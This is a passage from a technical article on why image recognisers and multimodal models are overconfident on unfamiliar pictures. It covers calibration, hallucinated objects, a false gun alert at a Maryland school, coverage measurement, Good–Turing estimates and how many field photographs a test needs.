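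SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately, so it can in principle give every label a low score. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of everyday human postures, found that SigLIP's scores were closer together than those of CLIP-type models and more sensitive to how the captions were worded. A low score from SigLIP may therefore be due to an awkward caption even when the object is in the image.

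### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network, the ReLU network, can make predictions with almost complete confidence on inputs far from its training data. ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that uses it divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a straight-line function of the pixel values.

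The proof multiplies all of an input's values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. These rates almost always differ between labels, so the highest score's lead keeps growing and confidence approaches 100%. With two labels, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

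The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have scores with identical slopes in the same region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine an ordinary trained network breaking this condition. A more important restriction is that the input values must be able to grow without limit, which pixel values cannot do. The theorem therefore does not prove that a photograph of a greasy mug will get a high score. The argument also does not apply to CLIP's final comparison, because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

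Vision models are often, but not always, highly confident about images unlike their training data. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles in ten categories. Its average confidence was 94.9% on test pictures from the same collection, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, for which all ten labels are wrong, and 82.5% on blurred random noise. But a network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 49.2% confidence on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

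### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, helped to make standard. Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

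ECE = the sum, over all groups, of (share of answers in the group) × (gap between its confidence and its accuracy)

The table applies this to a hypothetical recogniser that classifies 100 images from the same source as its training data and 100 field photographs, with the same spread of confidence for both sets.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right on source images | Gap | Right on field photographs | Gap |
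|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 points | 36 (60%) | 35 points |
| 75% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 5 points | 10 (50%) | 25 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 5 points | 9 (45%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 5 points on the source images and 0.6 × 35 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 28 points on the field photographs.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same probability, as long as that probability matches its overall accuracy.

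### Why good calibration does not carry over

That kind of uninformative calibration also fails when the mix of images changes. The recogniser described earlier identified 94.2% of mugs correctly on its source's own test and 63.8% in a kitchen. If it reports 94.2% confidence for every mug, its calibration error is zero on the source's test and 30.4 percentage points in the kitchen.

To be calibrated on both kinds of picture, the recogniser would need an average confidence of 98% on catalogue photographs and 60% on pictures of mugs in use, matching its accuracy on each. It can learn this only if the source of its training data contains enough pictures of mugs in use for it to make mistakes on. A developer who checks calibration on images from that source will probably miss the problem for the same reason.

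Training also tends to push confidence upwards. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more certain about them. They found that a large network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of tiny pictures, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a single number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 97.6% to 82.1%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T using labelled pictures kept out of training. For the CIFAR-100 network, this cut the ECE to 1.26%. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the pictures used to choose T come from the same distribution as the test pictures, and this assumption fails when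 T is chosen on catalogue pictures and the model is used on pictures from the field.

Ovadia and colleagues measured what happens when that assumption fails by distorting test pictures in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE in percentage points across these 80 distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
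|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less as the distortions grew stronger. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks held up better, possibly because such networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar pictures, which lowers their average confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit. But networks trained on the same catalogue may well make the same mistake. Tests with blur and noise don't reveal such shared mistakes, because they degrade the picture without changing the kind of mug it shows.

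### Newer classifiers are sometimes too cautious

These measurements describe networks from before 2020. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that later designs were better calibrated and more robust to shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that three newer ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low.

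On ImageNet-V2, a later replica of ImageNet's test set, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer classifiers fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of three older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. The newer models had been underconfident on the original test set, so this change brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Correcting a model's underconfidence on ordinary pictures can remove its protection against overconfidence on distorted ones. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary pictures from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but it left EVA's ECE on strongly distorted pictures 1.8 to 3.4 points higher than with no correction. A developer who tunes a model's confidence on catalogue pictures may therefore make that confidence less reliable in the field. Hekler and colleagues also tested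 four collections of medical images and found a different ranking of model designs, so findings from web pictures are a poor guide to specialised ones.

### Contrastive models

CLIP is fairly well calibrated when the correct label is among the candidates. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43 points and an average accuracy of 74.3% over ten datasets. ECE was 1.60 points on Caltech-101's uncluttered, single-object pictures and 9.12 on satellite images. On types of aircraft, CLIP was right only 35.9% of the time but had an ECE of 6.55 points, so its average confidence must have been low too.

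*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) attributes this to CLIP's training on a huge number of image-text pairs. However, the ten collections are an easy test because every picture belongs to one of the labels offered. They do not show what CLIP does with a picture that fits none of the labels, such as a door hinge when the list contains only crockery.

A change of setting can also distort CLIP's comparison of pictures with captions, because the pictures' embeddings shift while the embedding of the caption for "mug" stays the same. Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, estimate this shift from unlabelled pictures of the new setting and subtract it. They then correct for labels that the model favours too much, which they identify from its more confident answers. Average accuracy rose by 4.13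 points over plain CLIP for one version of the model and by 5.07 for another. The second step depends on the confident answers being mostly right, which is doubtful where training coverage is poorest.

### Models that answer in words

A multimodal language model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answer, or by writing a percentage when asked. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compared four such models and found that both figures could be close to 100% for a wrong answer, and that the models frequently put their confidence in wrong answers at 95% or more. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, the expected calibration error (ECE) stayed above 20 points under every way of asking. Those questions test reasoning as well as sight, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar images.

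Training can improve the confidence percentages a model states without necessarily making them depend on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether, under several training methods, a model's stated confidence tracked what it had seen, how it had reasoned and what it had answered. One method, VL-Calibration, lowered the ECE without strengthening this connection overall. For every method, the connection was weakest for what the model had seen. A model could get a low ECE by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, without learning to lower its confidence for an odd-looking mug.

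*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) examined the extreme case, in which a vision-language model receives no image. Calibration became much worse even where accuracy stayed fairly high.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers by hand to find out where confident mistakes come from. Among wrong answers with more than 40% confidence, the largest group described things or features that were absent from the image, or misread those that were there. In others, the model relied on what is usual instead of what the image showed, such as answering "10:10" for any clock. Because the 40% threshold is low, many of these mistakes were not what most people would call confident.

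### Not seeing or not knowing

A model can give a wrong answer about a picture because it failed to recognise the thing shown or because it lacked a fact about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues separated these causes for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (July 2026). They used 4,863 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. A typical question was which area an insect is native to. They had already dropped every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white picture.

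For each picture, the team asked the model whether it showed the correct subject, such as a pale tussock moth, and then asked the same about three incorrect subjects of the same kind. A model passed if it answered yes to the correct name and no to the other three. If it passed but got the original question wrong, the team asked that question again with the name included. A correct answer then meant the model had learned the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture alone.

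| Outcome | People, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, and answered only when given the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, but failed even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining answers were correct. On these figures, missing knowledge is a bigger problem than failed recognition. But the recognition check is lenient. On Bio-VQA, models picked the right organism from four options far more often than they could name it, and a yes-or-no question is easier still. A model might accept "pale tussock moth" and reject three random insects just because the creature in the image is furry. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check with too coarse an identification of what the image shows.

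Vo and colleagues also tested whether anything inside the models predicts a wrong answer. For things a model had recognised, the probability it gave to its own answer was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 30.0 on a 100-point scale where random guessing scored 29.6. A small classifier they trained on the model's internal numbers, taken before the model had written a word, scored 62.7. Those internal numbers evidently contain information about likely errors that is missing from the probabilities the models give to their answers.

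The team used such predictions to choose what kind of help GPT-5 would supply, such as a repaired image, the object's name or a relevant fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Most of this gain probably reflects GPT-5's knowledge, since the largest share usually came from cases where it supplied a fact.

### Objects that are not there

Models also report objects that a scene suggests but doesn't contain. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 29 models questions about sets of pictures, including whether an object was present and which picture it was in. On easy pictures, the models averaged 62.4% accuracy at judging whether an object was present. Accuracy fell to 51.9% when the team chose pictures that lacked the object but contained things usually found with it, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. It was about the same, 51.5%,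 when objects were small or partly hidden.

One would expect this from models that have learned which objects usually appear together. However, the team estimated those pairings from COCO's training pictures and did not examine the models' own training data. GPT-5, the strongest model on the misleading pictures, still got 88.6% right, so the average reflects small open models more than the best commercial ones.

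Declining questions that should not be answered seems to be a separate skill from not inventing objects. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) included questions that a model should refuse to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 88% of these and Qwen3-VL-8B failed 98%, although they failed only 9.5% and 14.0% of the questions about whether an object exists. Five LLaVA models failed every question they should have refused. The refusal questions may not all involve unfamiliar objects, so these rates do not measure how often a model would guess when shown an unfamiliar kind of stove.

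Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made things up more often than the older GPT-5.0 and 5.1. They suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to add unsupported claims, but they did not isolate that cause.

For current commercial models, error rates are easier to find than measurements of confidence. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used questions that students had found easy for people but that chatbots had got wrong in October 2025. On the questions with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. The test did not record confidence, so these models may have been unsure of some of their wrong answers.

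### Rejecting, abstaining and asking a person

A developer who can't trust a model's answers on unfamiliar images can try to catch those images first. A common method is to accept only images on which the model's confidence is above a threshold, set so that 95% of images from the same source as the training data pass. With the CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained, 78.3% of the house-number photographs also passed.

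They then trained the network to have low confidence on noise, including the versions of each noise image on which it was most confident. After this training, only 11.8% of the house numbers passed. But the results hardly changed for real photographs of the wrong things. The share that passed went from 66.7% to 67.7% for classroom photographs and from 69.8% to 67.8% for pictures from unrelated ImageNet categories.

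Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would only partly solve the problem. A mug in a sink looks unlike a catalogue photograph, but the user still wants the system to label it a mug. A filter that rejected everything unlike the catalogue would reject most images from a kitchen camera. Miller and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for models with a text list of labels. Settings that catch nearly all the listed objects also produce many false detections, and avoiding those means missing many real objects.

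Another defence is to abstain when confidence is below a threshold, which prevents low-confidence mistakes but not high-confidence ones. Suppose the recogniser in the invented calibration table answers only when its confidence is in the 95% group. It then answers 60 of 100 questions in both settings, but 90% of its answers are right on source images and only 60% on field photographs.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a small classifier to judge from a video model's internal numbers whether the model had seen enough of a video to answer. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 10 to 14 points on familiar kinds of data and 81 points on an outside test. On that test, the classifier was right 13.8% of the time with the old threshold and 86.8% of the time with one chosen for the new data, so it had the necessary information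 but the old threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold requires labelled examples from the new setting, and someone deploying a system for the first time may have none.

The remaining safeguard is to have a person review doubtful cases, as the milling-tool team plans to do. Because the confidence score determines which cases are doubtful, the person never sees the mistakes the model made confidently. Sending every alert to a person avoids that problem, but the outcome then depends on how people check each alert and whether their verdict reaches everyone who might act on the alert.

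### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert that looks for guns in security camera video raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

People had checked the alert before the police came. Omnilert told reporters that its reviewers had looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district's safety team. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that the system had worked as designed.

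The recogniser made the original mistake, and a breakdown in communication turned it into an armed response. The safety team reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the cancellation did not reach the principal in time to protect the student.

It is not publicly known whether gaps in the training data caused the error. In their statements, Omnilert and the school district discussed how the alert was handled, but did not say how confident the detector was or how many pictures of people holding phones, wallets and crisp packets it had been trained on. Too few such pictures could explain the error, but so could a blurred frame or an angle from which the packet looked like a gun. Omnilert's reviewers also let the image through, which is some evidence that the picture was ambiguous.

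Even a very accurate detector would raise false alarms of this kind, because guns are so rare in schools. Suppose a detector flags 99% of guns and only one in 10,000 other objects (these numbers are invented). On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99.99% of its alerts are correct. If a school's cameras see one gun for every million other objects, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one, so only about 1% of its alerts are correct. A confidence score calibrated on the test set would overstate the chance that an alert is correct by almost 99 percentage points on average. Outsiders investigating the Baltimore County error would need the original frame, the detector's score and a test on many similar pictures of harmless handheld objects.

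## How to measure coverage

People with access to the training corpus can measure coverage by examining what it contains. Everyone else has to test the model on field photographs and look for kinds of picture on which it fails. The model's confidence can't replace either method, because it doesn't show which kinds of mug the training left out.

### Finding combinations with too few examples

Counting how often a concept appears in captions and images measures coverage across categories. To measure coverage within a category, a developer can count combinations of attributes. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) develops this method for tables of data. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. Its coverage is the number of items that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold.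 Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish suggest a threshold of around 30.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pictures of mugs, with these invented counts:

| Setting | From the side | From above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| Table | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Sink | 4 | 33 | 37 |
| Total | 899 | 101 | 1,000 |

The pictures don't cover two combinations, mugs on a table from above and mugs in a sink from the side. A developer who checked settings and views separately would miss both gaps, because every setting and every view has at least 30 pictures.

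If the developer also records whether each mug is dirty, "dirty mug on a table from above" must be uncovered too, since it can match at most eight pictures. To keep the list short, Asudeh and colleagues report only maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered when any one of their fixed attributes is left open.

They tried this on a dataset of criminal records, using sex, age, race and marital status with a threshold of 10. Each value was covered on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which fixed only two attributes. One of those 19 was widowed Hispanic people, with two records. They then trained a simple classifier to predict reoffending, leaving all Hispanic women out of the training data. It was right 76% of the time overall, but less than 50% of the time for Hispanic women.

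An uncovered pattern suggests that a model may fail, but doesn't prove that it will. When men from the smallest racial groups ("other races") were left out of the training data, accuracy on them was 59%. When women from the same groups were left out, accuracy on them was 39%. Both had zero coverage, but the men apparently resembled the remaining records more closely. Each test used only about 20 people, so the percentages are rough.

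Ten attributes with five values each give 6¹⁰ patterns, or about 60 million, because each attribute can take any of its values or be left open. Asudeh and colleagues found that looking only for uncovered single values and pairs took about ten seconds, even with 35 attributes. Gaps in single values and pairs also affect the most pictures. A person still has to rule out impossible combinations. A person also has to choose the attributes, so the method misses gaps in any attribute nobody thought to record.

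### Images have no attribute columns

Unlike a table of criminal records that lists each person's age, a folder of photographs doesn't list attributes such as each mug's setting. Software could fill them in, but its errors can make a group look covered when it isn't. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023), Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh ran a well-known face-analysis tool on 3,000 portraits, of which 20 showed women. It was 96.5% accurate overall, but only 8% of the pictures it labelled as women were correct. These figures imply that it labelled about 100 pictures as women and was right about eight. With the team's threshold of 50 pictures, a developer relying on the tool would have concluded that women were covered.

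The team's alternative is to ask people about many pictures at once. A worker sees 50 portraits and answers whether any of them shows a woman. If none does, the set needs no more questions. Otherwise, the software splits the set in half and asks again, stopping once it has found enough portraits of women. On 1,522 portraits, this took 71 to 75 questions, compared with 284 to 386 when workers saw one picture at a time. The team's worst-case formula gives about 20,000 questions for a million pictures, which is affordable for one category but not for a whole web corpus.

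Mousavi and colleagues also measured how much a gap in the training data lowers accuracy. They trained a network to tell open eyes from closed ones, using only images of people without glasses. It averaged 91.5% accuracy overall and 81% for people with glasses. In a second test, they trained a network to classify gender using only white faces, and its accuracy on Black faces was one percentage point lower. As with the criminal records, the size of the gap in the data did not predict the size of the loss in accuracy.

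### Clustering the pictures of one category

Clustering sorts a category's pictures into groups without anyone listing attributes in advance. A network turns each picture of a mug into an embedding, software groups embeddings that lie close together, and a person looks at each group to see what its pictures share. One group might be white mugs on white backgrounds and another might be travel mugs.

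The groups that clustering finds depend on which features the network has learned. Madavath and colleagues clustered their catalogue pictures of milling tools using ready-made networks and compared the groups with the true variants. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. The best scores were 0.34 for head shape and 0.33 for tooth profile. Training a separate network on each attribute raised the scores to 0.97 and 0.95, but required labels for the variants. Each network's groups also barely matched the other attribute, with those from the head-shape network scoring below 0.03 on tooth profile.

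*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label. A network that has learned to ignore lighting may put dim and bright pictures in the same group, so a person looking through the groups for gaps may never notice that dim pictures are scarce.

A variant missing from the corpus can't form a group either. One way to detect such gaps is to cluster the corpus together with some field photographs and look for groups made up almost entirely of field photographs. Another is to run the dataset-guessing test on the two sources. If the classifier does no better than chance, even with plenty of pictures to learn from, the sources are probably similar. A high score is harder to interpret, because the classifier might separate catalogue mugs from kitchen mugs by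 fine texture even if both sources showed the same kinds of mug. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, their network still identified the source almost as well as before.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next picture will show a type not yet in the collection:

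unseen mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If n is the number of photographs and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next photograph shows a new type is about f₁ ÷ n. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 photographs of chairs from a furniture retailer into types and finds 45 types with a single photograph each. The chance that the next photograph shows a new type is then about 45 ÷ 1,000, or 4.5%.

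*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) explains why this works. If we remove one photograph from the collection of 1,000 and its type doesn't appear among the other 999, that photograph would have shown a new type had it arrived last. Repeating this for every photograph finds 45 such cases, because 45 types appear exactly once in the collection.

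The estimate has been proven accurate for large samples, however many types there are and however common each one is. Under the tightest guarantee cited, the typical (root-mean-square) error for n photographs is at most 1/√n, or 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 photographs. This is a worst-case limit, and the error is usually smaller when few types appear only once.

Estimates from small samples are less reliable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example with 15 observations, three of which are of types seen only once. The estimate is 20%, close to the true 21%, but with four such observations instead of three it would have been 27%. They pull the estimate towards 50% when types seen once dominate the sample. Predicting how many new types a much larger collection would reveal is harder still, because the usual formula becomes unstable once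 the additional sample is larger than the original one.

### The estimate applies only to the same source

The 4.5% is the chance that the next photograph from the same retailer shows a new type of chair. It gives no information about the next chair in a school, a café or somebody's garage. Those places could be full of stacking chairs, broken chairs and chairs under laundry that the retailer never photographs, and the 1,000 photographs would not show this. The method assumes that the next picture comes from the same source as the others, which is no longer true when a model trained on catalogue photographs goes into use.

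The photographs must also be drawn independently from that source. If the retailer publishes two pictures of every chair, no type appears exactly once and the estimate is 0%, even if the next product is quite likely to be new. Near-duplicates can therefore hide gaps in coverage, much as they inflate test scores when they appear in both the training and test sets.

The estimate also depends on how finely you define a type. It is 0% if "chair" is the only type and close to 100% if every scratch makes a new one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types with too few examples as well as those with none, and demonstrates the problem with data from wearable motion sensors. It divides the same recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 types by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The estimated share of use that falls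 in types with too few examples rises each time.

With still finer types, Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for hospital admissions and take the match as a sign that poor coverage is common across machine learning. This is weak evidence, because a different choice of types would have changed either figure. Both figures also rely on each type's observed share of the data instead of the Good–Turing formula, so they give no share to types that never appeared.

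*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) used an automated search to find estimators with about 20% lower mean squared error than the Good–Turing formula. This gain is small compared with the error from sampling the wrong source.

If the test pictures come from a different source than the pictures the model will see in use, a tester who knows how the two differ can correct for it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Good–Turing idea to estimate the chance that the next task will expose a new kind of failure. It weights each failure by how common that kind of task is in use, divided by how common it is in testing. If sinks make up 40% of use and 10% of the tests, a new kind of failure on a sink picture counts four times. The method can't correct for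 sinks if the tests contain none, because there are no sink failures to weight.

One method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if the tester checks it after every task and stops when it is low enough. In an experiment with records of coding agents, the method needed an average of 3,045 checked sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%.

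The simplest way to avoid the source problem is to apply Good–Turing estimation to photographs taken where the model will be used. If 30 types of chair appear exactly once among 200 chairs photographed there, about 15% (30/200) of future chairs there will be of types missing from those 200.

### Testing a model without its corpus

Outsiders can test a closed model on field photographs and score each subset separately. The clearest evidence that an average score isn't enough comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" to mean that a label contains unmarked subtypes and the model may do much worse on some of them.

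One study examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.87, which means it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

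About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated with a drain, so a hospital that chose this model for its average score of 0.87 would have been relying largely on its ability to recognise treated patients. The patients whose lives may depend on the diagnosis are those without a drain.

Some hidden subtypes involve no shortcut and are just harder to see, such as subtle hip fractures. A different model found about 90% of these, compared with 98.1% of hip fractures overall. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

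Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subtypes. An expert can list and label them before testing, but will miss any they don't think of. Someone can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes to notice. Software can cluster the test pictures and compare error rates between clusters. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many. On bone X-rays, it failed to separate out degenerative joint disease, even though the model did much worse on it (AUC 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall).

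Many testers divide test data by whatever attributes the records contain, such as age, sex or the make of scanner. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes testing on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and notes that it is possible only if those records exist. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter don't always correspond to the information most readily available to developers. For example, a hospital database might not record that a technician used an unusual exposure setting.

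Slices also overlap, so a low score on one may be caused by another. Mugs in sinks are more likely to be dirty and badly lit, so the sink, the dirt or the lighting could explain the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tried to separate such factors in mammograms. Distorted breast tissue raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses.

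This kind of test works on closed models because it requires only pictures and answers. Mousavi and colleagues cite an audit of gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that found they performed up to 35% worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The Dollar Street test of commercial services and Yu and colleagues' more recent test of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were audits of the same kind.

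A published benchmark is a poor substitute for field photographs. Nayeem and Rafiei checked the documentation of 16 datasets and benchmarks. All described where their content came from, but none specified the users or settings the scores were supposed to represent.

### How many photographs a test needs

Suppose a model makes no errors on 100 field photographs. If its true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't rule out an error rate of 3%. In general, when a test of n cases finds no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it instead of concluding that a drug is safe because nobody in a trial had a reaction.

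| Photographs, all correct | Error rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The milling-tool inspection required more than 99% reliability. Demonstrating that would take about 300 field photographs even if the model made no errors, and the team had only about a third of that number.

Each slice needs its own sample. If 5% of mugs in use are in sinks, a random sample of 100 will include about five of them. Even if the model gets all five right, its error rate on mugs in sinks could still be as high as 45%. It is better to collect a set number of photographs from each slice, such as 100 from each of eight slices, and then weight the results by each slice's share of use.

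Comparing two slices takes more photographs than measuring one. If their true accuracies are 90% and 80%, a tester needs about 200 photographs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing many slices also increases the risk that one looks good by luck. To be 95% confident that the error limits on 20 slices all hold, the tester has to replace the rule of three with a rule of six. No errors in 100 photographs then means that a slice's error rate could be as high as 6%, instead of 3%.

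These calculations assume independent photographs. A hundred pictures of the same three mugs are closer to three observations than to a hundred. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports that a classifier built with Google's Vertex AI made no errors on its internal test, but urges caution about the result. The researchers had removed identical files, but without patient records they couldn't prevent neighbouring slices of the same brain scan from appearing in both training and test data.

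### A procedure for one category

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model to recognise mugs, for example, could proceed as follows:

1. Write down where the model will work, what counts as a correct answer and the highest acceptable error rate. Set separate limits for missing a mug and for reporting one that isn't there.
2. List the ways mugs vary in that place, such as type, view, lighting and setting. Choose the slices that are common or where a mistake would be costly.
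3. If the corpus is available, look for uncovered patterns among single attributes and pairs. Use them to add slices to the test, not to predict accuracy.
4. Photograph many different mugs in many different places within the intended setting. For each slice, take at least 3 ÷ (acceptable error rate) photographs, or more if the model is likely to make some errors. Include similar scenes without a mug.
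5. Keep these photographs out of training and out of the choice of model, prompt and confidence threshold.
6. Run the exact version of the model that will be in use. Calculate the error rate and its upper limit for each slice.
7. Look through the mistakes for a shared trait that isn't on the list. If there is one, take new photographs to test it, because the old ones suggested the idea and will exaggerate the problem.
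8. Take a random sample of photographs from the place of use, sort the mugs into types and calculate f₁ ÷ n. If the result is higher than the acceptable error rate, keep collecting.
9. Rely on the model only for slices whose upper limit is acceptable, and have a person check the rest. Repeat the test when the model, the camera or the place changes.

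## What more data, filtering and rebalancing change

A developer who finds that a model fails on mugs in sinks can try to fix the training data. The problem may be a rare category, a missing variant of a common category, or a false cue that appears with the category so often that the model relies on it. No single remedy fixes all three. The simplest is to crawl more of the web in the hope of finding enough images of mugs in sinks.

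### The argument for scale

CLIP and similar models lose much less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when the test images change. On ImageNet-V2, a later replica of ImageNet's test set, accuracy drops by about 12 percentage points for most ImageNet models and about 6 for CLIP models. Years of work on better training methods had produced no comparable gain.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training corpus, its mix of images, the use of captions in training, the use of captions in testing, and the contrastive method itself. Better models tend to do better on every test, so the team used a measure that removes this general effect:

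effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected of an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text and another to sort them into categories. The network trained on text was about as robust as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions alone did not make models more robust. Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size as a cause of robustness by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

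Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse mix of images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied web pictures without paying anyone to label them. A bigger crawl therefore makes a model more robust only if it adds new kinds of picture.

### Removing the images that resemble the tests

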